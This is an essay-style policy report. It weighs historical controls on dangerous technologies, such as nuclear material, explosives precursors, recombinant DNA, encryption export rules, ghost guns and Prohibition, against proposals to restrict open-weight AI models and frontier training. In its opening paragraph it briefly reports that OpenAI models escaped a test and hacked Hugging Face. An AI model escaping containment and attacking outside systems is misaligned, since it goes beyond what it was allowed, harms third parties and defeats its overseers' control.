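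Independence from a model's owner also has everyday uses. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards interfered because the models' owners could not tell a victim from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

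Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, replies that free weights can create a dependence of their own. Chinese companies give away the model and sell the services around it, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically would exchange one dependency for another. Users who rely on new Chinese releases could indeed lose access to them if Beijing tightened its licences, but they would keep the models they already had and could modify them. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress.

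Authoritarian governments can download open weights too, and use them to read citizens' messages or write propaganda. They have far more computing power than any dissident, so the same model may help them more.

The argument from freedom is strongest against a ban on possession, because a ban would take away models that people already rely on. It is weaker against a limit on training new frontier models, provided the limit also applies to governments. If armies and intelligence services kept developing stronger AI while citizens could not, a pause would widen the gap in power that worries defenders of open models.

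## Which dangerous technologies have been kept out of private hands, and how?

Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of private hands for eighty years, mainly by guarding fissile material, because designing a bomb has not been much of an obstacle since the 1960s. Controls on dangerous chemicals are less effective because the ingredients also have ordinary uses. In genetics, scientists have voluntarily refrained from certain experiments, and found this easiest when the experiments promised little profit.

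### A bomb design from public sources

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might next try to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that gets government records declassified, has published documents on it. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions wouldn't reveal anything. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

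The work took three years, two more than the laboratory had planned. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, then told Dobson and Selden that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima's.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. They produced only a design, and Frank thought even stolen blueprints would give a bomb-maker only part of the necessary understanding.

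The plutonium for the bomb would have cost far more than the design. The experiment's estimate for the plants to make it was about $60 million, or some $600 million in today's money. Running the plants would take several hundred employees and about $10 million a year. A private group would struggle to pay for such plants, let alone hide them, so it would have to buy or steal the plutonium.

According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, counted 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which radioactive material was outside official control. Only 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and about 8% were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. When police seized material that could go into a weapon, they usually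 found grams of it, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. These figures leave out undetected incidents, but there is no sign that any private group has come close to a working bomb.

### Why nine countries have the bomb instead of twenty-five

Many governments could afford those plants, and in the 1960s most experts expected these governments to build them. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts and found that most had been too pessimistic.

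| Forecast | For the year | Nuclear powers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, 1963 | 1973 | At least 12 | 6 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, British defence analyst, 1966 | 1995 | Up to 32 | 8 |

The last column includes Israel from the late 1960s and India from its first test in 1974. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

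Yusuf explains that the forecasters confused being able to build a bomb with wanting one. A 1960 study listed 12 countries that could each produce a few weapons within five years, including Belgium, Canada and Switzerland. Of these, only China, France and India ever built any. *Toward a More Proliferated World* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and tough penalties for countries caught trying to build a bomb. Under the most important treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's governments promised not to build a bomb and to let IAEA inspectors check. The inspectors deal with governments and a limited number of nuclear sites, so they have never needed to look inside ordinary homes.

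Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, sees a parallel between nuclear weapons and AI. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI* (2026), he recalled that many smart people in the 1950s thought nuclear war was only a matter of time. He also said that the world got lucky, which is fair, since the small number of nuclear states is partly the result of wars and crises that could have gone differently.

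The barriers have not stopped governments that badly wanted a bomb. In August 1949 the CIA reported that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days after the report. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty may also be losing strength. According to SIPRI, the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, for the third review conference in a row.

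### What one insider sold

The worst known leak of nuclear technology came from inside a state programme. A.Q. Khan built the supply network for Pakistan's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, then used it to sell the technology abroad. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) describes deliveries to Iran, North Korea and finally Libya, which ordered an entire plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The plant required about a million parts, and a factory in Malaysia made many of them. Khan also supplied Libya with a weapon design.

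Khan had been selling for well over a decade by the time Western governments broke up his network. Intelligence agencies had informants inside it, and in October 2003 American and Italian authorities seized five containers of centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. The Libyan government gave up its weapons programmes two months later. It had paid either $100 million or $200 million (accounts differ), but much of the equipment had barely been unpacked because the country lacked people who could use it. Iran, which had people with the necessary skills, has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge.

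Frontier AI training resembles a plutonium programme in some important ways. It needs a lot of money, a large building and a scarce input with few suppliers (chips), all of which governments can watch. The resemblance ends when training finishes, because a file of weights is a finished product, whereas a bomb design is only a set of instructions. Khan had to find a million parts to copy an enrichment plant, but anyone with a fast connection can copy Kimi K3 in about three hours. The buyer of a stolen centrifuge also has to learn how to run it, while a model's skills are already in its weights. Unlike plutonium, AI hardware is also already in people's homes, since perhaps 100 million households own a gaming card. The nuclear record therefore gives some hope for controlling frontier training, but very little for controlling models that people have already downloaded.

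### Explosives from ordinary chemicals

Some chemicals that can be used in home-made bombs also bleach hair or feed crops, so governments cannot ban them all and instead restrict the strongest versions. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the public from buying certain substances above set concentrations. EU countries can license people with a legitimate need to buy something stronger, but no licences are available above a second limit, on the grounds that a weaker product or a substitute will do the same job.

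Control of explosives precursors depends mostly on sellers. In HCPN's *Precursors to explosives*, the Luxembourg government asks them to train staff to spot suspicious purchases, check stocks regularly and report anything suspicious within 24 hours.

The European Union concluded in 2019 that its 2013 rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. However, the EU was assessing its own law, and nobody can count any attacks it prevented. The men who attacked Brussels in March 2016 used home-made explosives even though the 2013 rules were in force. Before there were any EU-wide rules, Anders Behring Breivik bought fertiliser for his 2011 bomb in Oslo by registering a farming business. Norway's security police had received his name months before the attack, on a customs list of people who had bought from a Polish chemicals dealer, but had not followed it up. The 2019 regulation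 requires sellers to ask business customers who they are and what they want the chemicals for. This would have made Breivik's purchase riskier, though he could have lied.

Rules like these could work for companies that rent out AI chips, which could check the identity of anyone who wants thousands of chips and leave small customers alone. But someone who has downloaded a model and owns a graphics card never has to buy anything again, so sellers don't get the repeated chances to notice that they get when a bomb-maker uses up the chemicals and comes back for more.

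### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved with its money

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provides the best evidence so far of what a rich private group can do with chemical weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, several trained scientists, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought chemicals through its own companies so that its orders looked commercial, and it spent millions on a plant meant to produce the nerve agent sarin by the tonne.

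The plant never worked as planned. In June 1994 the cult released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a hurriedly made, impure batch that injured thousands and killed 14, including one woman who died of her injuries 25 years later. Its leader had prophesied an apocalyptic war, and the cult had prepared to kill on a vastly larger scale. It had also tried to make biological weapons, which are not known to have killed anyone.

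Aum's sarin attack on the subway is weak evidence that bans on chemical weapons fail, because Japan hardly had a ban at the time. Making sarin did not become a crime in itself until the month after the attack. The police had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound in 1994, but they were cautious about acting against a religious organisation and did not raid it until two days after the attack. The international Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons and sends inspectors to chemical plants, came into force in 1997.

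The Aum case does show how many things have to go right for an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has to buy the ingredients, make the weapon, keep the project secret and carry out the attack, with a 30% chance of success at each step. Its overall chance is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If an AI model doubled the chance of making the weapon, the overall chance would double to 1.6%. If controls on sales then cut the chance of buying the ingredients from 30% to 10%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.5%, which is lower than it was without the AI.

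Controls on materials can partly make up for a dangerous model in private hands. But Aum's chemists failed largely because of practical problems that a patient expert might have helped them solve, and a very capable model could give the same help. The cult's poor results in 1995 are therefore less reassuring than they used to be. They are also little guide to the risk of losing control of an AI, since a superintelligent system would not depend on its owner's skill with chemicals.

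### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, one that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

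In July 1974 Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, yet nobody is known to have defied it.

About 140 scientists and some lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed that a few experiments should not go ahead for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into formal guidelines in June 1976, and each university set up a committee to apply them.

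The strict pause lasted seven months. The NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, as experiments accumulated without the accidents people had feared.

### Why biologists complied

The techniques were new, and few laboratories had the enzymes and skill to use them. Most of these laboratories in the United States depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the NIH could lose funding for all their other work. Scientists also needed their colleagues to review their papers and hire their students. The people asking for the pause led the field and would have gained the most from pressing ahead.

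Researchers also gave up little. They put off some experiments for a matter of months, could do other work in the meantime, and knew that a meeting to settle the rules was coming. Hardly anyone was making money from the technology at the time. Genentech, the first big company in the field, began in April 1976, two months before the NIH published its guidelines. Those guidelines did not bind private companies.

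Competition soon strained the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said they destroyed the material when they realised this and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA. A journalist made the incident public several months later, and the Senate held a hearing.

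AI in 2026 has some of the features that made the 1974 pause possible. Few organisations can train a frontier model, and some of their leaders say they might welcome a joint slowdown. But these organisations are companies with investors and customers, and the pauses now under discussion could last for decades. Biologists could also resume work by weakening the bacteria so that an escape would do less harm, and nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a superintelligent system. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short halt while a small group writes rules, but not for MIRI's treaty.

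### Genetic engineering at home

The pause did not keep recombinant DNA out of private hands, and Berg's group never meant it to. About forty years later, an American company called The Odin was selling kits for less than $200 that let hobbyists alter the genes of harmless bacteria in their kitchens. Community laboratories in many cities offer better equipment and some supervision. German law forbids genetic engineering outside licensed laboratories, so using such a kit at home there can be a crime.

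Amateurs are still far from being able to make a dangerous disease. They would need the organism or its complete DNA, and skills that professionals take years to learn. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against known dangerous organisms, although most countries don't require this. As with explosives, the method has spread to the public, but suppliers keep some control over the worst uses. AI has no similar ingredient for suppliers to control, unless the harm itself requires one, as a biological attack does.

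### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo. The change affects every cell of the future child and can pass to that child's children. More than 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do this.

The equipment is easy to get. CRISPR, a tool from 2012 that cuts DNA at a chosen place, is cheap, and thousands of fertility clinics handle embryos every day. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that tens of thousands of people could do such work alone, and that mostly taboo holds them back. A scientist who breaks the taboo loses funding and colleagues. He concludes that a ban on superintelligence would not need a police state either, if enough people came to see building one as unacceptable.

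One scientist is known to have broken the taboo. In November 2018 He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. He confirmed the trial after a journalist found it in a public register. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans but had given no public warning. His university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. He left prison in 2022 and has since proposed new embryo research that would not involve pregnancies.

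If one in 20,000 capable people broke the ban, 99.995% obeyed it, a rate few laws match. But if the forbidden act could have killed everyone, that one violation would have made the ban a failure six years after CRISPR arrived.

Germline editing also tempts people much less than AI does. Clinics can already test embryos for many inherited diseases and implant a healthy one, so few parents need editing, and any other benefit might take decades to show. Violations are also easier to detect, because each one requires a pregnancy and produces a child whom doctors may later examine, while a person who trains a forbidden model at home leaves no such evidence. Even so, the taboo may not last. In 2025 several American start-ups backed by private investors began work on embryo editing.

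### Stopping before anyone can start

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread out of control. They called on researchers not to create one and on funders not to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

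The scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would take a large research effort. Private individuals therefore have nothing to copy yet, and nobody has had the chance to cheat. The effort to prevent mirror bacteria is also the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence, because both aim to stop something before it exists, when the fewest people would have to cooperate.

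Mirror-image cells differ from superintelligence in the steps that lead to them. Researchers want single mirror-image molecules as medicines because the body would break them down more slowly, and they can make these molecules without building a whole cell. The line between the two kinds of work is hard to draw in places, but nobody's business depends on building the cell. With AI, the work that makes a model more useful to paying customers is largely the same work that might lead to superintelligence.

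### Were people really tempted?

The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases in which people had strong reasons to pursue a technology but held back. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued* draws lessons from three of them.

- Geoengineering, in this case reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most experiments.
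- Nuclear power has met bans in some countries, such as Italy, and safety rules that made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics boards and medical custom ruled them out until other trials had finished.

In each case, social norms did much to restrain the technology, especially when regulation backed them. Regulators also had more reason to block than to approve, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something good. Stopping the use of a technology also slowed its development. Nuclear plants, for example, had been getting cheaper as companies learned from building them, but that learning slowed when construction did. AI Impacts is unsure how far this would apply to AI, where dangerous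 research might advance with little public use.

Norms can also break down suddenly. Geoengineering research was nearly taboo until one prominent article appeared in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. AI Impacts doubts that a similar taboo would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated, so the study covers less than its title suggests.

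AI Impacts itself raises the weightiest objection, which is that these technologies had huge benefits for society, but it is unclear who could have collected them. Geoengineering, for example, would help everybody by cooling the planet but earn its builder nothing. Pfizer might not have made much more money from a vaccine that arrived a month earlier. If no company or government stood to gain a great deal, then nobody had to resist a strong incentive. AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power, and points to the $10 billion that Microsoft had recently invested in OpenAI. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later.

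The objection only partly weakens the three cases. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and some of that would have gone to identifiable companies. Still, the rewards in AI are larger and arrive sooner, so norms would probably restrain it less easily than these cases suggest.

Restraint on nuclear power has been strong, but it has varied by country. Italy closed its reactors while France, next door, kept dozens running. The same level of restraint on AI would be too weak if one superintelligent system could endanger the whole world.

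## What happened when governments tried to control computers, files and home-made goods?

The United States has tried to stop the spread of fast computers, strong encryption, untraceable guns and alcohol. Each attempt probably reduced or delayed use for a time, but none ended it. Officials had the most success controlling factories, shops and software companies, and the least controlling files anyone could copy and goods people could make at home.

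### The supercomputer limit that kept rising

In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine that could do 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to export anything faster. The government wanted to keep machines that could help design weapons away from hostile states. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), such controls had been fairly simple when the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all of them American.

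Then ordinary computers reached the limit, and the government raised it seven times in eight years. From 1996 the limit varied by country, and the table shows the limits for Russia and China.

| Announced | Licence needed above (civilian buyers) | Licence needed above (military buyers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
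| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 974-fold between 1994 and 2002, doubling about every ten months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the supercomputer threshold of twelve years earlier.

In 1999, some consumer computers became fast enough to fall under US export limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by congressional auditors, listed single processors from AMD and Motorola that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers. Apple used the Motorola chip in its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for homes and offices, and Tom's Hardware reports that the rules applied even to the entry-level model. Apple ran an advertisement about the restriction that showed tanks surrounding the computer. The rules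 were milder than the advertisement implied, since a civilian in Russia or China could still buy a G4 if the seller notified the US government and no agency objected within ten days. In January 2000 the limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 MTOPS, which solved the problem.

The government eased the rules because it believed the computers were too widely available to control, Johnson (2000) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf in *Export Controls*. Officials did not think the machines had become harmless. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new American warplane, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which military buyers in Russia and China could by then get without a licence. FreightWaves' *U.S. Commerce Revises Rules for Exports of High-Performance Computers* quotes President Clinton saying that business computers had "become commodities", with sales of 5 million expected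 the following year.

The limit also applied to each machine separately, but people were learning to link many cheap machines into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective for this reason. The limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, and clusters built from freely available parts had reached about 70,000. In 2005 the countries that coordinate export controls agreed to replace MTOPS with another measure.

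### Did the limit have to rise so fast?

There is good evidence that foreign buyers could not easily get around American export controls by buying or building equally powerful computers elsewhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that American companies dominated the world market and that their only global competitors were three Japanese firms, whose government had similar rules. Russia had apparently never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and observers put it three to ten years behind the West. Clusters of linked computers were also hard to run without a manufacturer's software. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster could not do the work of a single powerful machine, although the State Department thought clusters had made control impossible.

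To justify raising the export limit in 2002, the government predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (2002) reports that GAO contacted all ten and found only one that made them. The prediction came from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the higher limit. The old limit was a small burden on the industry, since companies applied for only 16 licences in 2001 to export machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15.

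Some computers got past the controls. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 machines went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. China allowed no inspections of imported American computers until 1998, and by early 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but could seldom tell how it was being used.

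### The lesson for FLOP thresholds

As ordinary machines approach a fixed limit, regulators can raise the limit and give up control of everything below it, or they can keep it and police ordinary machines. Export officials could raise theirs because they mainly wanted to stay ahead of rivals. Johnson described the threat from an export as depending on how well the United States could respond. Selling old machines did less damage if American designers had moved on to faster ones.

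A pause aims to prevent any training run that could produce a superintelligence. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do so, it would be no safer once thousands of people could afford it, so regulators would have to keep the limit where it was, or lower it as algorithms improved.

Single processors passed the 2,000 MTOPS export limit in less than four years. MIRI's draft treaty allows 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, or about 160 good gaming cards. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold each year, one card at today's price will reach that limit in about 17 years. So hardware would overtake MIRI's limit much more slowly than it overtook the export limits of the 1990s. Better algorithms are a bigger problem because inspectors cannot count them.

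MTOPS failed partly because it ignored clusters, and a limit in FLOP has a similar gap. The same limit applies whether a developer trains a model from scratch or distils a stronger one, although distillation can produce a far more capable model with the same amount of computing. Regulators could add the computing that went into the stronger model, but only if they knew which model the developer had copied.

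Someone also has to decide when to change the limit. Congress required the president to justify each increase in writing, covering the supply of similar computers abroad, their military uses and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications incomplete, but the limits still went up. The European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, lets the European Commission revise that figure unless the Parliament or the member states object. A pause would need at least as strong a check, because companies would have a strong incentive to ask for a higher limit.

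The export rules say little about policing households, because an American could own any computer at all.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon. Americans could use it freely within the country but needed a licence to send it abroad.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption. He was reacting to a Senate bill that urged communications companies to make sure the government could read messages. Other people posted PGP online, and copies soon reached foreign countries. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a weapon, then dropped the case in January 1996 without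 charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's code as a book, which was exempt from the export rules and could be scanned by readers abroad.

The government also tried to offer encryption that it could decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, meant mainly for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with a court order could combine the halves and listen to a call.

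The Clipper chip began each call by sending a block of data that identified it, so that the police could tell which key they needed to decrypt the call. A 16-bit checksum was meant to prove that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could defeat this check by generating random blocks until one passed. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so this took less than an hour on average, and the police could then no longer identify the key. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones anyway, since better encryption was free and legal. Splitting the keys between two agencies didn't win much trust either, because both belonged to the same government. Schemes in which several organisations would jointly approve what AI chips may run could face the same distrust.

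### The Bernstein case and the end of the export rules

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he would need a licence under the arms export rules, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech. In May 1999, two of three appeal judges found the licensing system unconstitutional, but the appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case.

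They never decided it, because the government changed the rules first. From January 2000 companies could export consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified officials.

### Did the encryption controls fail?

US export controls on encryption are usually considered a failure. The encryption program PGP spread abroad almost as soon as it was released, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. But the rules had a large effect on what big companies sold.

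The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to go on reading foreign messages, and most foreigners used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape gave American users of its web browser 128-bit keys and most foreigners 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Lotus, another software company, got permission to sell software with 64-bit keys abroad by giving the NSA 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

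The rules affected Americans too. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that many companies had weakened the products they sold in the US because they preferred to sell one version everywhere.

How long the controls delayed strong encryption depended on the user. Foreign hobbyists hardly had to wait, while foreign businesses that relied on American browsers waited about five years, from the first secure browsers in the mid-1990s until 2000. Most people's private messages lacked strong protection for much longer, and WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages from end to end only in 2016. The export rules don't explain all of that delay, since they had been relaxed sixteen years earlier. PGP was also hard to use. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with it in the late 1990s, only a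 third succeeded.

The delay did lasting damage to security. Many websites kept supporting the weak export keys long after anyone needed them, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force roughly a third of secure sites to use them.

An open-weight model that fits on a gaming graphics card is in much the same position as PGP. A government could change the AI that comes with phones and office software, which is what most people use, without affecting enthusiasts' copies.

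### Gun files and gun kits

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published files for a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down because posting them might break the law on arms exports. Wilson did so, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

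His group sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the group publish the files. Several states sued to stop the release, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it the day before it was due. The Commerce Department has since taken over the rules, and anyone who wants to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet now needs its permission. People who looked for the files could find them throughout these years.

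ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 home-made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, a 17-fold increase. These "ghost guns" have no serial numbers, so investigators have trouble tracing them. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and the federal figures don't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits.

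The US government tried to control home-made guns by regulating the sellers of gun kits. A 2022 rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) treated kits as firearms if a buyer could readily turn them into working guns. Licensed sellers therefore had to put serial numbers on kits and check buyers' backgrounds, as with finished guns. Federal law still didn't require people who made guns for their own use to mark them.

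In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the ATF's "ghost gun" rule by seven votes to two, over the objection of gun companies and others that a box of parts is not a firearm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the majority reasoned that people name man-made objects after their purpose, so an unfinished weapon can still be a weapon if its purpose is obvious. The Court found the rule valid for at least some kits and left open whether others fall outside the law. Courts could face a similar question about AI, because the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also covers systems that someone could easily modify to meet its definition of superintelligence.

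California, which tightened its own law in 2022, provides some evidence that such controls work. The governor's office reports in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) that police there recovered 17% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37% fewer than in 2021. The figures imply a fall of about 24% between 2021 and 2024, so the decline began well before the Supreme Court's ruling. The governor released the numbers while promoting new gun laws. Firearm homicides also fell by 19% in 2025, so there may have been fewer crime guns to find. Still, ghost guns were far more common nationwide in 2023 than in 2017, and a decline in a state that acted early against kits is consistent with the controls having some effect.

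### Printers that refuse to print guns

Two states now want 3D printers to block the printing of guns. A New York law signed in May 2026 sets up a panel of experts to write standards for software that would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. New printers will need the software from 2029, or later if the panel decides the technology isn't ready.

California followed in September with a 3D printer law that depends on ASTM, an organisation that publishes technical standards for industry. Fabbaloo's *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* says the state's Department of Justice must watch until July 2027 for an ASTM standard on blocking the printing of guns. Once ASTM publishes one, the department has two years to write its own rules, according to Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence. Manufacturers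 then get further time to comply. Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026) reports that the law exempts existing printers, of which there are more than 3 million worldwide by one industry estimate.

In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, an employee of Physna, which makes shape-matching software, says the technology is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the laws but doesn't expect them to work, because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. In *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the California law as a threat to privacy and free speech. Stricter software would also reject more harmless objects.

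These printers would be the closest thing so far to home computers that block dangerous programs. Recognizing a gun part is easier than recognizing a dangerous AI model, because software can compare the part's shape with known examples, whereas dangerous and harmless models are both long lists of numbers.

Even very strict gun laws do not prevent every shooting. Japan's laws are very successful by ordinary standards, and shootings there usually kill only a handful of people a year. But in 2022 a man killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a home-made gun.

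### How much did Prohibition reduce drinking?

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Legal sales ended, so nobody kept records of how much people drank. The economists Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. It stayed there just after repeal and took about a decade to return to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

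Other estimates are lower. Mark Thornton, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute think tank, cites the economist Clark Warburton's finding that people bought about 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) estimates that the national ban cut deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by 10% to 20%. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased consumption, perhaps because it made alcohol more attractive or failed to raise prices much.

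These disagreements are partly about how much people would have drunk without Prohibition. Drinking had been declining since 1910, and it reached its lowest point during the depression of 1921, when people had less money. Prohibition therefore probably caused only part of the initial 70% fall. For the later years, most of the evidence fits a reduction of somewhere between 20% and 40%.

### Home production and the cost of enforcement

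Alcohol needs only sugar or fruit, yeast and time, and no government could ration those. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, people broke Prohibition laws openly and on a massive scale, with bootleggers, secret bars and "bathtub gin". The law allowed households to make cider and fruit juice, which many let ferment, and California's grape growers profited from this.

Enforcement of Prohibition grew with the illegal trade. Agents seized about 96,000 stills and other pieces of distilling equipment in 1921 and about 282,000 in 1930. The annual budget of the federal agency responsible rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million during the 1920s, and the Coast Guard spent a similar amount chasing smugglers. The government also lost the taxes it had collected on alcohol, which became a strong argument for repeal once the Great Depression cut its other income.

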